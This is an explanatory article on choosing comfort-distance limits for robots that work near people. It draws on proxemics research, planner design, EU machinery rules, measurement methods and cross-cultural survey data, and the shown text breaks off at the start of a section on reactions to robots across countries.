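# Whose comfort should limit a robot's behavior when people differ

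## Why a robot needs a comfort limit as well as a collision limit

Robots that work among people need a collision limit, which keeps them from striking anyone. They also need a comfort limit, which restricts how close, fast or assertive they may be, to prevent discomfort in people they never touch. But people differ, so a distance that suits one person is too close for another and may keep the robot too far from a third to be useful.

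Imagine a robot that brings patients their medicine in a clinic waiting room. It rolls up to each chair, stops and holds out a cup. It touches nobody, spills nothing and brakes in good time. One man takes his cup without looking up from his phone. The woman beside him pulls her feet under her chair well before the robot arrives, and an older patient leans back until his head touches the wall. The robot's log shows three deliveries and no incidents.

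By the usual engineering standard, nothing went wrong there. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Factors*, their proposal for designing human-shaped robots, that traditional automation concentrates on technical guarantees such as collision avoidance. They argue that human-shaped robots raise further questions, including whether the robot should act at all and under whose authority. People read intent into a human-like body, so to the patient against the wall, an arm coming forward may look like somebody reaching for him.

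### Hall's zones

Proxemics is the study of how people use and defend the space around them. Its best-known scheme comes from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who in 1966 divided the space around a person into four zones. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, summarize them this way:

| Zone | Distance | What Hall associated with it |
|---|---|---|
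| Intimate | 0–46 cm | Close relationships; blurred vision, body heat and smell |
| Personal | 46–122 cm | Friends; clear vision, more talk |
| Social | 122–210 cm | More formal dealings; sight and hearing only |
| Public | Over 210 cm | Louder voices, little eye contact |

The clinic robot's job will often involve passing a paper cup inside the personal zone, which Hall associated with friends.

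Hall thought cultural norms were the most important influence on these distances, and that what counts as intimate in one culture may be personal or social in another. The support for this was often only anecdotal, as Sorokowska and colleagues note, but later research shows that preferences vary by country. Hall was also describing distances between people, and the scheme rests partly on body heat and smell, so it isn't obvious that the same boundaries should apply to a robot.

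Roboticists adopted Hall's zones anyway, usually rounding the edges of the personal zone to 0.45 and 1.2 meters. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2025), in *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation*, reviewed 34 experimental papers from 2020 to 2024 and found several teams still using Hall's circles. Other researchers have replaced the circle with an egg shape that leaves more room in front, an ellipse, or a lopsided shape with less room on the side of the person's dominant hand. The findings conflict even on whether people want more space in front of them or behind them. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, and only one took place outdoors. Distance was measured in 23 papers and comfort in 11, so many of the studies recorded where the robot was but not how people felt about it.

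Hall's numbers are therefore useful as a vocabulary but a weak basis for a rule. Even if they were exactly right, a designer would still have to decide how the robot should use them.

### Comfort as a cost and comfort as a hard constraint

A robot's planner is the software that chooses one path out of many possible ones. A designer can put comfort into it as a cost, which the planner may trade against the task, or as a hard constraint, which the robot may never break. With comfort as a cost, the planner looks for the path *p* that will

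minimize *T*(*p*) + *w* · *D*(*p*)

where *T* is the time the task takes, *D* is the discomfort the path causes, and the weight *w* is an exchange rate between the two. With comfort as a hard constraint, the planner has to

minimize *T*(*p*), subject to *d*(*p*) ≥ *L*

where *d* is the smallest gap between the robot and any person along the path, and *L* is the comfort limit.

An invented example shows how a weighted penalty and a hard constraint differ. Let discomfort be the number of centimeters by which the robot comes inside 120 centimeters of a person. Passing a seated patient at 80 centimeters then gives a discomfort of 40, while going round the row of chairs takes six extra seconds. If the weight *w* is 0.1 seconds per centimeter, the close pass carries a penalty of four seconds, so the robot takes it. Doubling *w* raises the penalty to eight seconds, so the robot goes round. If somebody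 then leaves a trolley in the aisle and the detour grows to twenty seconds, the robot passes close again, although neither the patient's position nor the weight has changed. With a hard constraint of 120 centimeters, the robot goes round every time, and waits if that route is blocked.

When a designer makes comfort a constraint instead of part of the cost function, the robot can no longer come uncomfortably close to people to save time. If *D* adds up everyone's discomfort, a planner can frighten one patient badly to spare ten others a little discomfort. A constraint that holds for each person separately rules out that trade.

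The drawback of a hard limit is that sometimes no permitted path exists. When a robot stops among people because it can't find a path, the field calls this the freezing robot problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the difficult situations that arise often. A planner that weighs penalties always has a least bad option, however large the weights, but a planner with a hard constraint may have none, so somebody must decide beforehand whether the robot will then wait, speak up or call a nurse. Waiting can also harm people, since the robot may be blocking a doorway and the medicine it carries will be late.

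A limit on distance has to cover only the robot's own movements. Otherwise, a curious child could make the robot break the rule by walking up to it. Handovers are a harder problem. A robot that must stay 120 centimeters away may not be able to pass anyone a cup unless the rule lets it approach a patient who beckons it closer or leave the cup on a table.

A hard constraint also makes the robot's behavior depend heavily on a single number, *L*. Suppose a patient's comfort distance, the closest approach she accepts without discomfort, is 150 centimeters. If the software knows this, a cost gives her some protection out to 150, while a constraint at 120 gives her full protection up to 120 and none beyond it. The same constraint keeps the robot 70 centimeters farther than necessary from her neighbor, who is comfortable at 50. A designer can reduce this problem by combining the two methods, with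 a minimum distance that the robot must always keep and a cost that rises as the robot nears it. A design by Clavero and colleagues, described by Nahum and colleagues, would supply the cost part. It draws a bell-shaped hill around each person on the robot's map, with separate widths for front, back and sides, and changes the hill's shape with what the person is doing.

### What current guidance asks for

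The guidelines by Francis and colleagues came out of a 2022 symposium on social navigation, the study of how robots should move around people. They set out eight principles, with safety first and comfort second. Comfort here means the absence of annoyance and stress. A robot can make people uncomfortable by, for example, coming too close, cutting them off, moving too fast or jittering.

The formal version of the scheme treats comfort and the rest of the first seven principles as objectives for the robot to optimize alongside its main task. The eighth principle, context, determines how much weight each one gets at a given moment. The paper's definition of a socially navigating robot sounds stricter: one that interacts with those around it in such a way that their experience is "not degraded or is even enhanced." Taken literally, that is a constraint, whereas a weighted objective lets the robot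 degrade people's experience somewhat whenever the task is worth enough.

There is a good case for weights, though. In one example from the symposium, a hospital robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, and arriving matters more than politeness. Francis and colleagues also point to narrow corridors and small elevators, where the standard distances don't fit and people adjust their expectations along with the robot. A comfort limit needs exceptions for such cases, but exceptions don't require a sliding weight. A hospital could keep a hard limit and list the emergencies that suspend it. Staff would then make the decision in advance, and patients could read it and object. If the decision is made by setting a weight instead, few people outside the design team will ever see it.

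*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the health and safety requirements that machines must meet before manufacturers may sell them in the EU. Its section on moving parts covers both the risk of contact and "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery." Manufacturers must prevent both in ways suited to people who interact with the machine and to people who share a space with it "without direct collaboration." OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, gives an example of this second situation in which a worker passes a mail delivery robot in a hallway.

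That second situation matters because it can cover bystanders, people near a robot who don't own or use it and didn't choose to meet it. A separate section on ergonomics goes further, requiring manufacturers to eliminate discomfort and psychological stress or reduce them to the minimum possible, but only for the "operator." The regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. That probably includes the nurse who loads the cups but not the patient who flinches.

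It is arguable how far the stress requirement protects that patient. The regulation's obligations apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and it defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Read narrowly, that excludes a moment's fright. But the drafters may have named psychological stress beside the risk of contact because they wanted manufacturers to address it even where nobody gets hurt. The text gives no distance or speed that would help decide. It does set a hard legal limit for machines that operate with some autonomy, whose control systems must not let them act beyond their "defined task and movement space." That limit concerns where the machine may go, regardless of how the people there feel.

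Any figures are likely to come from technical standards. *Signed, sealed, delivered*, from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, reports that the official request for standards under the EU's Machinery Regulation includes the ergonomics of psychological stress. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date the EU corrected from the 14 January first printed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the EU's AI Act in 2026 reduced the number of that act's duties that apply to machinery. The Machinery Regulation's own health and safety requirements still apply in full, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

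### Why the average is the wrong number, and three alternatives

Neither the guidelines nor the regulation specifies whose comfort should set the limit. Designers may be tempted to measure many people and use the average.

Suppose half the clinic's patients are content with the robot at 50 centimeters and half want it no nearer than 130. A limit set at the average, 90 centimeters, is farther than necessary for the first half and too close for the second. Real preferences may cluster more around the middle, but a limit set there would still let the robot come too close to roughly half the people it meets.

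An average can also obscure the needs of a small group. If 95 of 100 patients are comfortable with a robot stopping 80 centimeters away and the other five need 160, perhaps because they use wheelchairs and can't easily back away, the average is 84 centimeters. A robot using that limit would stop at about half the distance those five need. The average also depends on who was measured, so a figure from university students may be a poor fit for a clinic full of elderly patients.

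The average minimizes the total squared gap between the limit and each person's own comfort distance, so it would be a sensible choice if stopping 30 centimeters too far away were as bad as stopping 30 centimeters too near. But in the waiting room, a robot that stops too far away makes a patient stretch for the cup, while one that comes too near frightens them. The man with the phone gains nothing from his extra space that could make up for what the woman next to him loses. Deciding how much worse a fright is than a stretch takes a judgment about people's claims on one another, which can't be derived from measured distances.

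Designers and researchers have three main ways of making that judgment.

A conservative default sets one limit for everyone, far enough away to respect most people's comfort distances. The robot then needs no information about the particular people in the room, but it stays farther away than many of them would like.

Personalization sets the limit separately for each person, using their choices, their reactions or what the system infers about them. The robot can bring the cup right up to the man with the phone and keep its distance from the next patient. But the system has to learn something about each of them first, and it can be wrong.

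With a negotiated norm, the people affected agree on the rule, either on the spot or through a public process. This suits corridors and sidewalks, where one path takes the robot past many people at once. The norm's fairness depends heavily on who gets a say.

A clinic could combine all of these, with a cautious limit for newcomers, a closer approach for patients who ask for one, and an agreed rule for the corridor. Whichever it chooses, it needs a way to tell when a person has become uncomfortable, and a patient who politely takes the cup may show little sign of discomfort.

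## Measuring when a person becomes uncomfortable

A clinic that wants to know how close its robot may come to patients can ask them beforehand, let them stop the robot, question them after it has passed, or record their eyes and movements. These methods all produce numbers, but the numbers measure slightly different things, and each method misses some kinds of discomfort.

### Imagined distances on paper

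The cheapest method doesn't use a robot. In 1972 Duke and Nowicki published a scale that *A Multimethod Assessment of Personal Space* describes as the most widely used paper-and-pencil measure. In it, people imagine themselves at the center of a room with lines radiating outward. *Biased distance estimation in social anxiety disorder* describes a computer version, in which a figure at the edge of a circle represents a friend or a stranger. Participants mark the point on the line between themselves and the figure where its closeness would become uncomfortable. The figure appears at eight places around the circle, three times each as a friend and as a stranger, so each participant makes 48 marks.

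The line is 90 millimeters long and the figures are 12 millimeters tall. If a figure stands for someone 1.7 meters tall, each millimeter on the screen represents about 14 centimeters of floor, and a slight slip of the hand changes the answer by more than that. The marks are better at showing who wants more room than how much they want. According to *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, the marks correlate with real-life distances at 0.52 to 0.76. Squaring those correlations shows that the marks account for about 27% to 58% of the variation in real distances.

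Questionnaires are cheap enough to use on a large scale, as Sorokowska and colleagues did in 42 countries, but their respondents imagined a person rather than a robot. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) found in *Making Appearances* that people are more lenient when a robot breaks a social norm than when a person does, so even honest answers about a stranger may not apply to a robot.

### The stop-distance test

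In a stop-distance test, a robot or a person approaches the participant, who halts the approach when they start to feel uncomfortable. The remaining gap is the participant's comfort distance.

In *‘Hey robot, please step back!’*, Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey (2014) measured how close a robot meant to carry small goods around hospitals could come before people felt uncomfortable. Thirty-five people used a gamepad to drive the box-shaped robot, about a meter tall, toward themselves along a mock hallway. On average, they stopped it 77 centimeters away. For the sideways distance, they stood as close to the passing robot as they could without feeling uncomfortable, which averaged 40 centimeters.

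People give fairly consistent answers when they repeat the test. Welsch, von Castell and Hecht (2019), in *The anisotropy of personal space*, ran it twice with 24 students, using a stranger instead of a robot. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.85 when the stranger approached and 0.94 when the student did. Individual answers typically shifted by 10 to 15 centimeters, so a designer can't infer much from a smaller difference.

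Results from different laboratories are harder to compare. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had 41 seated people stop a walking humanoid robot with a mouse button, and recorded the distance only after the robot had stopped. The robot therefore kept approaching while people pressed the button and while it came to a halt. At its speed of 0.4 meters per second, half a second of delay brings the robot 20 centimeters closer than the person wanted, unless the person presses early to allow for it. They also measured from the center of the robot to the center of the chair, whereas Lauckner and colleagues measured from the robot's shell to the participant's body.

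Some testers replace the physical robot with a virtual one. Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, had students stop a small real robot and a virtual copy shown in the room through a tablet screen, in an order that varied by student. The stopping distances matched for some students and differed by almost a meter for others. A statistical correction removed 58 to 88 percent of the error for the students the team tried it on, but fitting it still required the real robot. Li (2018), in *Comparing human-robot proxemics between virtual reality and the real world*, also found that people's preferred distances from Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 meters tall, differed between a virtual reality headset and real life.

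Even a perfectly accurate stop-distance test records only when someone decides to act. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a smaller room lowered people's comfort ratings without detectably changing where they stopped the robot. Participants may also be reassured by holding a gamepad, which the woman in the waiting room doesn't have. In a comparison published in 1980, the stop-distance test, the paper scale and a task with silhouettes all proved reliable, but none correlated with the distances that researchers recorded by a disguised method.

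### Ratings after a fixed pass

A tester can also set the distance, rather than letting participants choose it, and ask afterward how comfortable they were. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) did this in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, using robots that passed people without stopping, as delivery robots usually do.

Twenty people stood still on marked footprints while the robot Pepper passed in front of them, behind them, or on either side. The robot's center passed 50, 70 or 90 centimeters from the person's center. Another 21 people did the same with a wider wheeled vehicle at 60, 80 and 100 centimeters. Each person experienced 24 passes at 0.35 meters per second, and after each pass they walked to a computer to rate their comfort from 1 to 7. When Pepper passed beside someone's shoulder at 50 centimeters, the gap was about five centimeters, given Pepper's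 width and the participants' average shoulder width.

Comfort rose with distance, but it also depended on where the robot passed. Pepper's average comfort score was 5.47 when it passed in front of people and 4.19 when it passed behind them, with the two sides in between. The vehicle's scores differed less, at 5.36 in front and 4.87 behind. Some participants explained that they could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, but couldn't see where it was going.

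The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings, in which comfort *C* depends on the passing distance *d*:

*C* = 1 + *a* · (1 − exp(−*d*² / 2σ²))

Here *a* determines how high comfort eventually rises, and σ determines how much distance that takes. When Pepper passed in front of a person, *a* was 6.15 and σ was 41.5 centimeters. When it passed behind, *a* was 3.92 and σ was 35.7 centimeters. With these values, comfort with passes behind a person levels off at about 4.9, a rating that a pass in front reaches at 59 centimeters. The experiment tested distances only up to 90 centimeters, so the plateau is partly a projection. If it holds, extra distance can't make a pass behind someone as comfortable as a moderately close pass in front, and the robot should choose a route where the person can see it.

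Participants in this early work stood still and only had to judge the robot. Neggers and colleagues suggest that someone busy with another task might not notice a robot behind them, and might be startled when one suddenly appears in front. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation*, a 2024 conference paper, reports that people wanted more distance from a robot approaching from the front than from behind. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a robot approaching someone may need a differently shaped zone from one passing by.

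Ratings can also show how quickly discomfort grows. Welsch and colleagues placed their students at 15 distances from the stranger and had them rate each one on a scale with 100 points for "too close" and 100 for "too far". Each centimeter too close added about 1.35 points of discomfort, while each centimeter too far added only 0.46. This supports treating too close as the worse error, at least between people. Individual students' discomfort began to rise as soon as the stranger came inside their own boundary. Averaging the ratings obscured this by creating an apparent band, around 85 to 100 centimeters, where small intrusions hardly mattered.

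The wording of the question matters as well. In research published in 2023, 80 people in two Bosch laboratories, one in Germany and one in California, answered five kinds of question after a robot had approached or passed them. The questions covered discomfort, feeling safe, whether the robot moved as expected, whether its way of moving was acceptable, and whether it had come too close. The answers correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.81, yet the average scores differed at every distance. Bosch's own transport robot did best on the question about coming too close and worst on the one about discomfort, against a taller robot shown with and without a human face on its screen. A manufacturer could therefore choose the winner by choosing the question. (The transport robot's raters were German and the taller robot's mostly American, so the ranking may partly reflect who answered.)

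The researchers proposed combining all five kinds of question into one scale. This makes the result less sensitive to the wording of any one question. A clinic setting a comfort limit should still look at the discomfort answers separately, because a patient may feel safe and still want the robot to back off.

### Predicting discomfort from eyes and motion

A working robot can't ask people to fill in a questionnaire every time it passes them, so researchers have begun trying to infer comfort from sensor data. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) tried this with Ameca, a stationary humanoid robot 187 centimeters tall with silicone skin on its face. Nineteen people wore eye-tracking glasses and chatted with it for three minutes at each of four distances, from 2 meters down to 0.5. After each conversation they rated their comfort out of 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more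 as comfortable.

They then trained several models to tell comfortable conversations from uncomfortable ones, and tested each model on people whose data it had not seen. The best was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple thresholds. It was right 67.1 percent of the time and had an F1 score of 0.73. The F1 score combines the share of comfortable cases a model finds with the share of its "comfortable" labels that are correct. But the published scores imply that 64.5 percent of the cases were comfortable, so a program that labeled every case comfortable would be right almost as often and would have a higher F1 score of 0.78.

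The smallest pupil diameter in each recording was the most useful clue to a person's comfort. But pupils also respond to mental effort and light. The researchers kept the lighting constant, whereas the light in a waiting room with windows changes. Everyone also started 2 meters from Ameca and moved closer, so we can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of getting used to the robot or tired of it.

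In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) predicted pedestrians' comfort from motion alone. Thirty-two volunteers each walked toward a wheeled robot five times in a hallway 3.2 meters wide and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The robot moved at 1.4 meters per second for half of the volunteers and 2.8 for the rest. An operator steered it by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself.

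Of the six variables the researchers examined, comfort was most closely related to the shortest projected time to collision, meaning how soon the robot and person would meet if neither changed course or speed. The closest distance between them came next, followed by the robot's speed. The sharpness of the robot's turns and its sideways distance from the person as it passed were not reliably related to comfort. Time to collision depends on how fast the gap is closing as well as on distance. A robot two meters away leaves a person two seconds if the gap is closing at one meter per second, but only half a second at four.

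The team built three simple predictors and tested them on the 145 trials with complete data. People had rated 95 of those trials comfortable and 50 uncomfortable.

| Predictor | Uncomfortable trials detected (of 50) | Comfortable trials wrongly flagged (of 95) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 35 | 48 | 56.6% |
| Time to collision | 40 | 63 | 49.7% |
| All six variables | 32 | 31 | 66.2% |

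Labeling every trial comfortable would have given an accuracy of 65.5 percent, almost the same as the best predictor's. Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the predictors on the data they had used to design them, which probably inflated the results. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for protecting people, because it gives a false alarm, which sends the robot on a detour, the same weight as a missed case, which leaves somebody frightened. The predictor with all six variables missed 18 uncomfortable trials, more than either of the others, and had the highest accuracy only because it raised fewer false alarms.

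None of this would justify letting a robot come closer because its software judges a person comfortable. The motion results are a reason for designers to make the comfort limit depend on speed as well as distance. However, Lauckner and colleagues found no difference in stopping distance between 0.6 and 0.8 meters per second, though they thought those speeds might be too similar to show one.

### Whose discomfort goes unrecorded

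People who dislike robots are less likely to volunteer for a robot experiment. Twenty of the 32 participants in the hallway study were already familiar with mobile robots, and Jafari and colleagues judged that the group trusted robots more than neutral populations do.

This bias distorts estimates of coverage, the share of people who are comfortable with a given limit. Suppose one in five clinic patients needs a robot to stay at least 150 centimeters away and the rest are comfortable at 100. If only one in 20 volunteers needs the larger distance, a 100-centimeter limit will appear to cover 95 percent of people but will cover only 80 percent of the clinic's patients.

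Other participants put up with discomfort without pressing the button. Lauckner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the robot stopped by itself at 50 centimeters for safety, and about 40 percent of participants let it come that close. Some of them may have been happy to have it even closer, while others may have been waiting for somebody else to intervene, but the recorded distance is the same for both.

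Outward behavior can mislead in the same way. Most participants in *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) found the robot's closeness unnecessary and invasive. Yet participants frequently turned toward it and moved closer instead of asking it to move, which the paper attributes to the habits of face-to-face conversation. Someone watching only their movements could easily have concluded that they liked having it near.

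Some people can't give the signal that the test relies on. Participants had to say "stop" to the physical robot in the study by Nigro and colleagues, and click a mouse in the study by Gao and colleagues, where all participants had normal or corrected eyesight. Kushina and colleagues discarded three recordings because the eye data were too poor. A patient who can't speak, is slow to move their hands, or is blind and notices the robot only when it is very near will either be missing from the results or be recorded with a comfort distance that is too short.

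All of these errors tend to bring the robot closer than people want. A careful tester would therefore offer several ways to stop the robot, note who declined to take part and why, and record a missing signal as unknown rather than as consent.

### Growing used to a robot

Habituation means that a reaction weakens with repeated exposure. When participants in Lauckner and colleagues' study repeated the test, their average frontal distance at the higher speed fell from 82 to 73 centimeters. The averages in the other three conditions fell by two or three centimeters, but only one of those changes was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that people get used to robots very quickly.

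That may be so, but they recorded only where people stopped the robot, not how those people felt. Participants may have grown more comfortable, but they may also have learned how quickly the robot braked and pressed the button later, or seen little point in objecting. In the hallway study by Jafari and colleagues, average comfort was almost the same on the fifth encounter as on the first. Five encounters in one session can't show how comfortable a nurse would be after meeting the same robot every day for a year.

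To tell comfort from resignation, a tester would have to record how close people let the robot come and how comfortable they feel, over several weeks. People who let it come closer and rate it as more comfortable have probably grown used to it, while those who let it come closer but still give low ratings are more likely to have given up. A clinic could also offer regular patients an easy way to keep the robot farther away and see how many use it. It should count the patients who have started sitting in another room, because average ratings will rise if the most uncomfortable patients leave.

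## How comfort distances differ between countries, groups and individuals

A manufacturer that sells the same delivery robot to clinics around the world can't test patients in every country. It may hope instead to look up a comfort distance for each country, or for women, older people and other groups. Whether that works depends on how far apart the group averages are and how much people differ within each group.

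### A survey of 42 countries

In 2013, Sorokowska and colleagues gave the same paper questionnaire to 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each sheet showed two human figures, A and B, at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimeters. Respondents imagined being A and marked how close B could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them. To reach ordinary residents rather than students, the researchers recruited through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls.

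They report average distances of 135.1 centimeters for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close persons. These numbers can't really be averages. The article shows each country's result only on a chart, but Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020) used graphics software to read off the values for 40 countries in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*. By their readings, no country's average is as high as the reported 135.1 centimeters for strangers or as low as the reported 31.9 for close persons, since none is above 135 for strangers or below 37 for close persons.

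| Who is approaching | Published "average" | Average of the 40 country values | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 135.1 cm | 103 cm | Argentina, 77 cm | Romania, 135 cm |
| An acquaintance | 91.7 cm | 79 cm | Argentina, 59 cm | Hungary, 107 cm |
| A close person | 31.9 cm | 56 cm | Norway, 37 cm | Saudi Arabia, 96 cm |

The published figures match the intercepts of the researchers' statistical model. An intercept is what a model predicts when every other variable is zero, which here seems to mean a newborn in a country with an average temperature of zero degrees and a score of zero on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure from 0 to 1. For a 39-year-old in a country with an average temperature of 15 degrees and an index of 0.75, the model predicts about 98 centimeters from a stranger. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), two of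 whom had also run the original survey, analyzed the European part of the data in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*. They report that most of their countries average less than 100 centimeters in all three situations. A designer who took 135 centimeters as the world's typical distance from a stranger would overestimate it by about 30 centimeters.

The distances people preferred in each country don't match Hall's predictions very well. Hall expected people in "contact cultures" (southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries) to stand closer together than people in North America, northern Europe and Asia. Argentines and Peruvians fit this pattern, preferring to stand 77 and 81 centimeters from a stranger. But Colombians preferred 116 centimeters and Saudis 125, while Americans and Germans preferred 95 and 96.

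The distance a country's people prefer from strangers is also a poor guide to the distance they prefer from close persons. Romanians wanted the most room from strangers but, as the British Psychological Society pointed out in its summary of the survey, were among those who let a close person come nearest. Norwegians were near the middle for strangers and let close persons come nearer than anyone else did. This matters for robots because nobody knows whether a patient who meets the same robot every morning still responds to it as a stranger. In the average country, people let an acquaintance come 24 centimeters closer than a stranger, a bigger difference than that between most pairs of countries.

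The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. Romania's position at the top is based on 56 people, 48 of them women. The Serbian respondents were 25 years old on average and the Swiss 49, so part of the apparent difference between countries may come from who filled in the form.

### Sex, age and climate

Women wanted 3.67 centimeters more distance from a stranger than men did, and 2.65 centimeters more from an acquaintance. Women and men wanted practically the same distance from people they were close to. The difference between the sexes for strangers was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Hong Kong, Brazil, Austria and India.

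Most older studies found the opposite, that women prefer to stand closer than men do. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that social norms may have changed, and that many of the older studies didn't make clear whether they were about strangers or friends. Their own questionnaire didn't specify whether B was a man or a woman. If women tended to picture a man approaching and men tended to picture a woman, the survey may have measured how people feel about unfamiliar men as much as how women and men differ. Neither result is much help for a robot that doesn't look human.

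The difference is only 3.67 centimeters, whichever direction is right. That is well within the error of the stop-distance tests that designers use to set a limit, and a robot moving at 0.4 meters per second covers it in less than a tenth of a second.

Age made even less difference. For acquaintances and close persons, each year of age added 0.08 centimeters, so a 70-year-old would want about 4 centimeters more than a 20-year-old. For strangers, the researchers found no reliable effect of age. Older patients may still need more room from a robot because they are slower to step aside, but a question about a comfortable conversation wouldn't measure that.

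Temperature had a larger effect. For every degree by which a site's yearly average was warmer, people let strangers come 0.82 centimeters closer but kept close persons 1.27 centimeters farther away. If two sites were 20 degrees apart, people at the warmer one would let strangers come about 16 centimeters closer and keep close persons about 25 centimeters farther away. The researchers wonder whether physical warmth makes people feel friendlier, whether couples in cold places stand close to keep warm, and whether infections in hot countries discourage intimacy. But when they tested the prevalence of parasites, it did not predict the distances, and neither did development, population growth or how strongly people favor their own group. Warm and cold countries also differ in many other ways, so this correlation does not justify letting a robot come closer on a hot day.

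### The spread inside a country

Sorting people by country would help a robot a great deal if everybody in a country wanted roughly the same distance. The authors put the standard deviation for each country in a supplement, but their main results allow a rough estimate. The standard error of a slope, meaning the uncertainty in it, depends on how scattered people's answers are:

standard error ≈ σ / (*s* · √*n*)

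Here σ is the spread of answers among people in the same country, *s* is the spread of their ages and *n* is the number of people. The published standard error for the effect of age on distance from strangers is 0.04, *s* is typically about 11 years and *n* is 8,943, so σ is roughly 40 centimeters. Because the standard error is rounded, σ could be anywhere from the mid-30s to the mid-40s.

The 40 country averages have a standard deviation of only 13 centimeters, compared with 40 centimeters among people within one country. Squaring these gives variances of 169 and 1,600, so country accounts for about a tenth of the total variation in how much room people want from a stranger.

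If answers follow a bell curve, about one in six Americans wants more room than the average Romanian does, and about one in six Romanians is content with less than the average American wants. A robot that used one distance for Americans and another for Romanians would still misjudge many people in both countries.

The estimate of how much people differ is probably too high. Some of the 40-centimeter spread must come from respondents who marked the line carelessly or weren't sure how long a meter looks on paper. If the real spread were 30 centimeters, country would account for about 16 percent of the variation, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

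### Distances during the pandemic

The survey dates from 2013, so a designer who relies on it has to assume that people's preferences have stayed roughly the same. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption in *COVID-19 and social distancing*. They combined two large international surveys with nearly 14,000 respondents in total, one conducted two years before the pandemic and the other in May and June 2021, when infection rates had fallen for a while.

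Preferred distances were 54 percent larger in the second survey. They had grown in every country and for every type of relationship, and most among people who considered themselves vulnerable to disease. An increase of 54 percent would add about 56 centimeters to the earlier average of 103 centimeters from a stranger, which is nearly as much as the difference in preferred distance between Argentina and Romania.

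A culture's preferred distance can seem settled and still shift within a few years by as much as the gap between the cultures that differ most. A clinic that set its robot's limit from good local data in 2019 would have been bringing the robot much too close by 2021. Two surveys aren't enough to tell whether preferences later returned to their earlier level, but they are a good reason to put a date on any comfort limit and to measure again after a major scare.

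The respondents also reported touching other people more often during the pandemic than before it, which Croy and colleagues had not expected. People may have kept away from strangers while hugging their families more. The distance people mark on a questionnaire may also partly reflect what they think they ought to do. If so, the 54 percent overstates how far they would have moved away from an approaching robot.

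Fear seems to affect how people perceive distance as well as how much distance they prefer. According to *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), people who were very afraid of the virus saw others as closer than they really were and also wanted more space. A frightened patient may therefore object to a robot even when its sensors show that it is keeping the distance the rule requires. Correcting the patient's estimate wouldn't remove the discomfort.

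### How pedestrians actually move

*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of camera recordings of robots and pedestrians, which show what people do rather than what they say they want in questionnaires. The recordings come from eight sites in five countries. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum in Japan. Human operators controlled the robots, which included four-legged machines, a small rover and a motorized suitcase.

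At seven of the sites, cameras also filmed the area from above. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the team's findings about pedestrians come from Singapore, Japan, Germany and the United States. Software tracked the walkers in 43.5 hours of video, and people checked and corrected the tracks, which produced about 72,000 walking paths. For every pair of moving pedestrians who came within four meters of each other, the researchers recorded the distance between the two when they were closest and each person's direction from the other at that moment.

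The clearest difference between countries was which side people passed on, which tended to match the side they drive on. Pedestrians in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, they tended to pass on the left, although the habit was weaker in narrow corridors. In crowded places, people often formed lanes and followed closely behind one another.

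Spacing varied much less between countries. In open areas, people kept similar distances in front of themselves everywhere, though slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. At the three sites with data from both open areas and corridors, people passed closer to each other's sides in the corridors. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in side clearance to culture, because corridors with the same label can have different widths.

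The recordings can't establish that the questionnaires exaggerate differences between countries, or that people everywhere keep the same distance. Japan and Singapore weren't in the 42-country survey, and respondents in the two countries that appear in both, Germany and the United States, gave nearly identical survey answers. The method also makes sites look alike because it ignores pairs that stayed more than four meters apart and doesn't separate friends walking side by side from strangers crossing paths. Students on a campus are mostly young and may come from many countries, so the people recorded in Singapore may not all be Singaporean.

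The corridor data show a problem with using conversational distances for a moving robot. In the American and Singaporean corridors, people kept about 2.5 meters clear in front of them, more than twice the distance the average survey respondent wanted from a stranger in conversation. Walkers probably need the extra room to turn or stop. A clinic that based its robot's limit on the survey might choose a distance that works for handing over a cup but is too short for meeting a patient head-on in the hallway.

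### Reactions to robots in different countries

All of these distances are between people. Researchers have compared countries' reactions to robots much less often, and usually with pictures or simulations.

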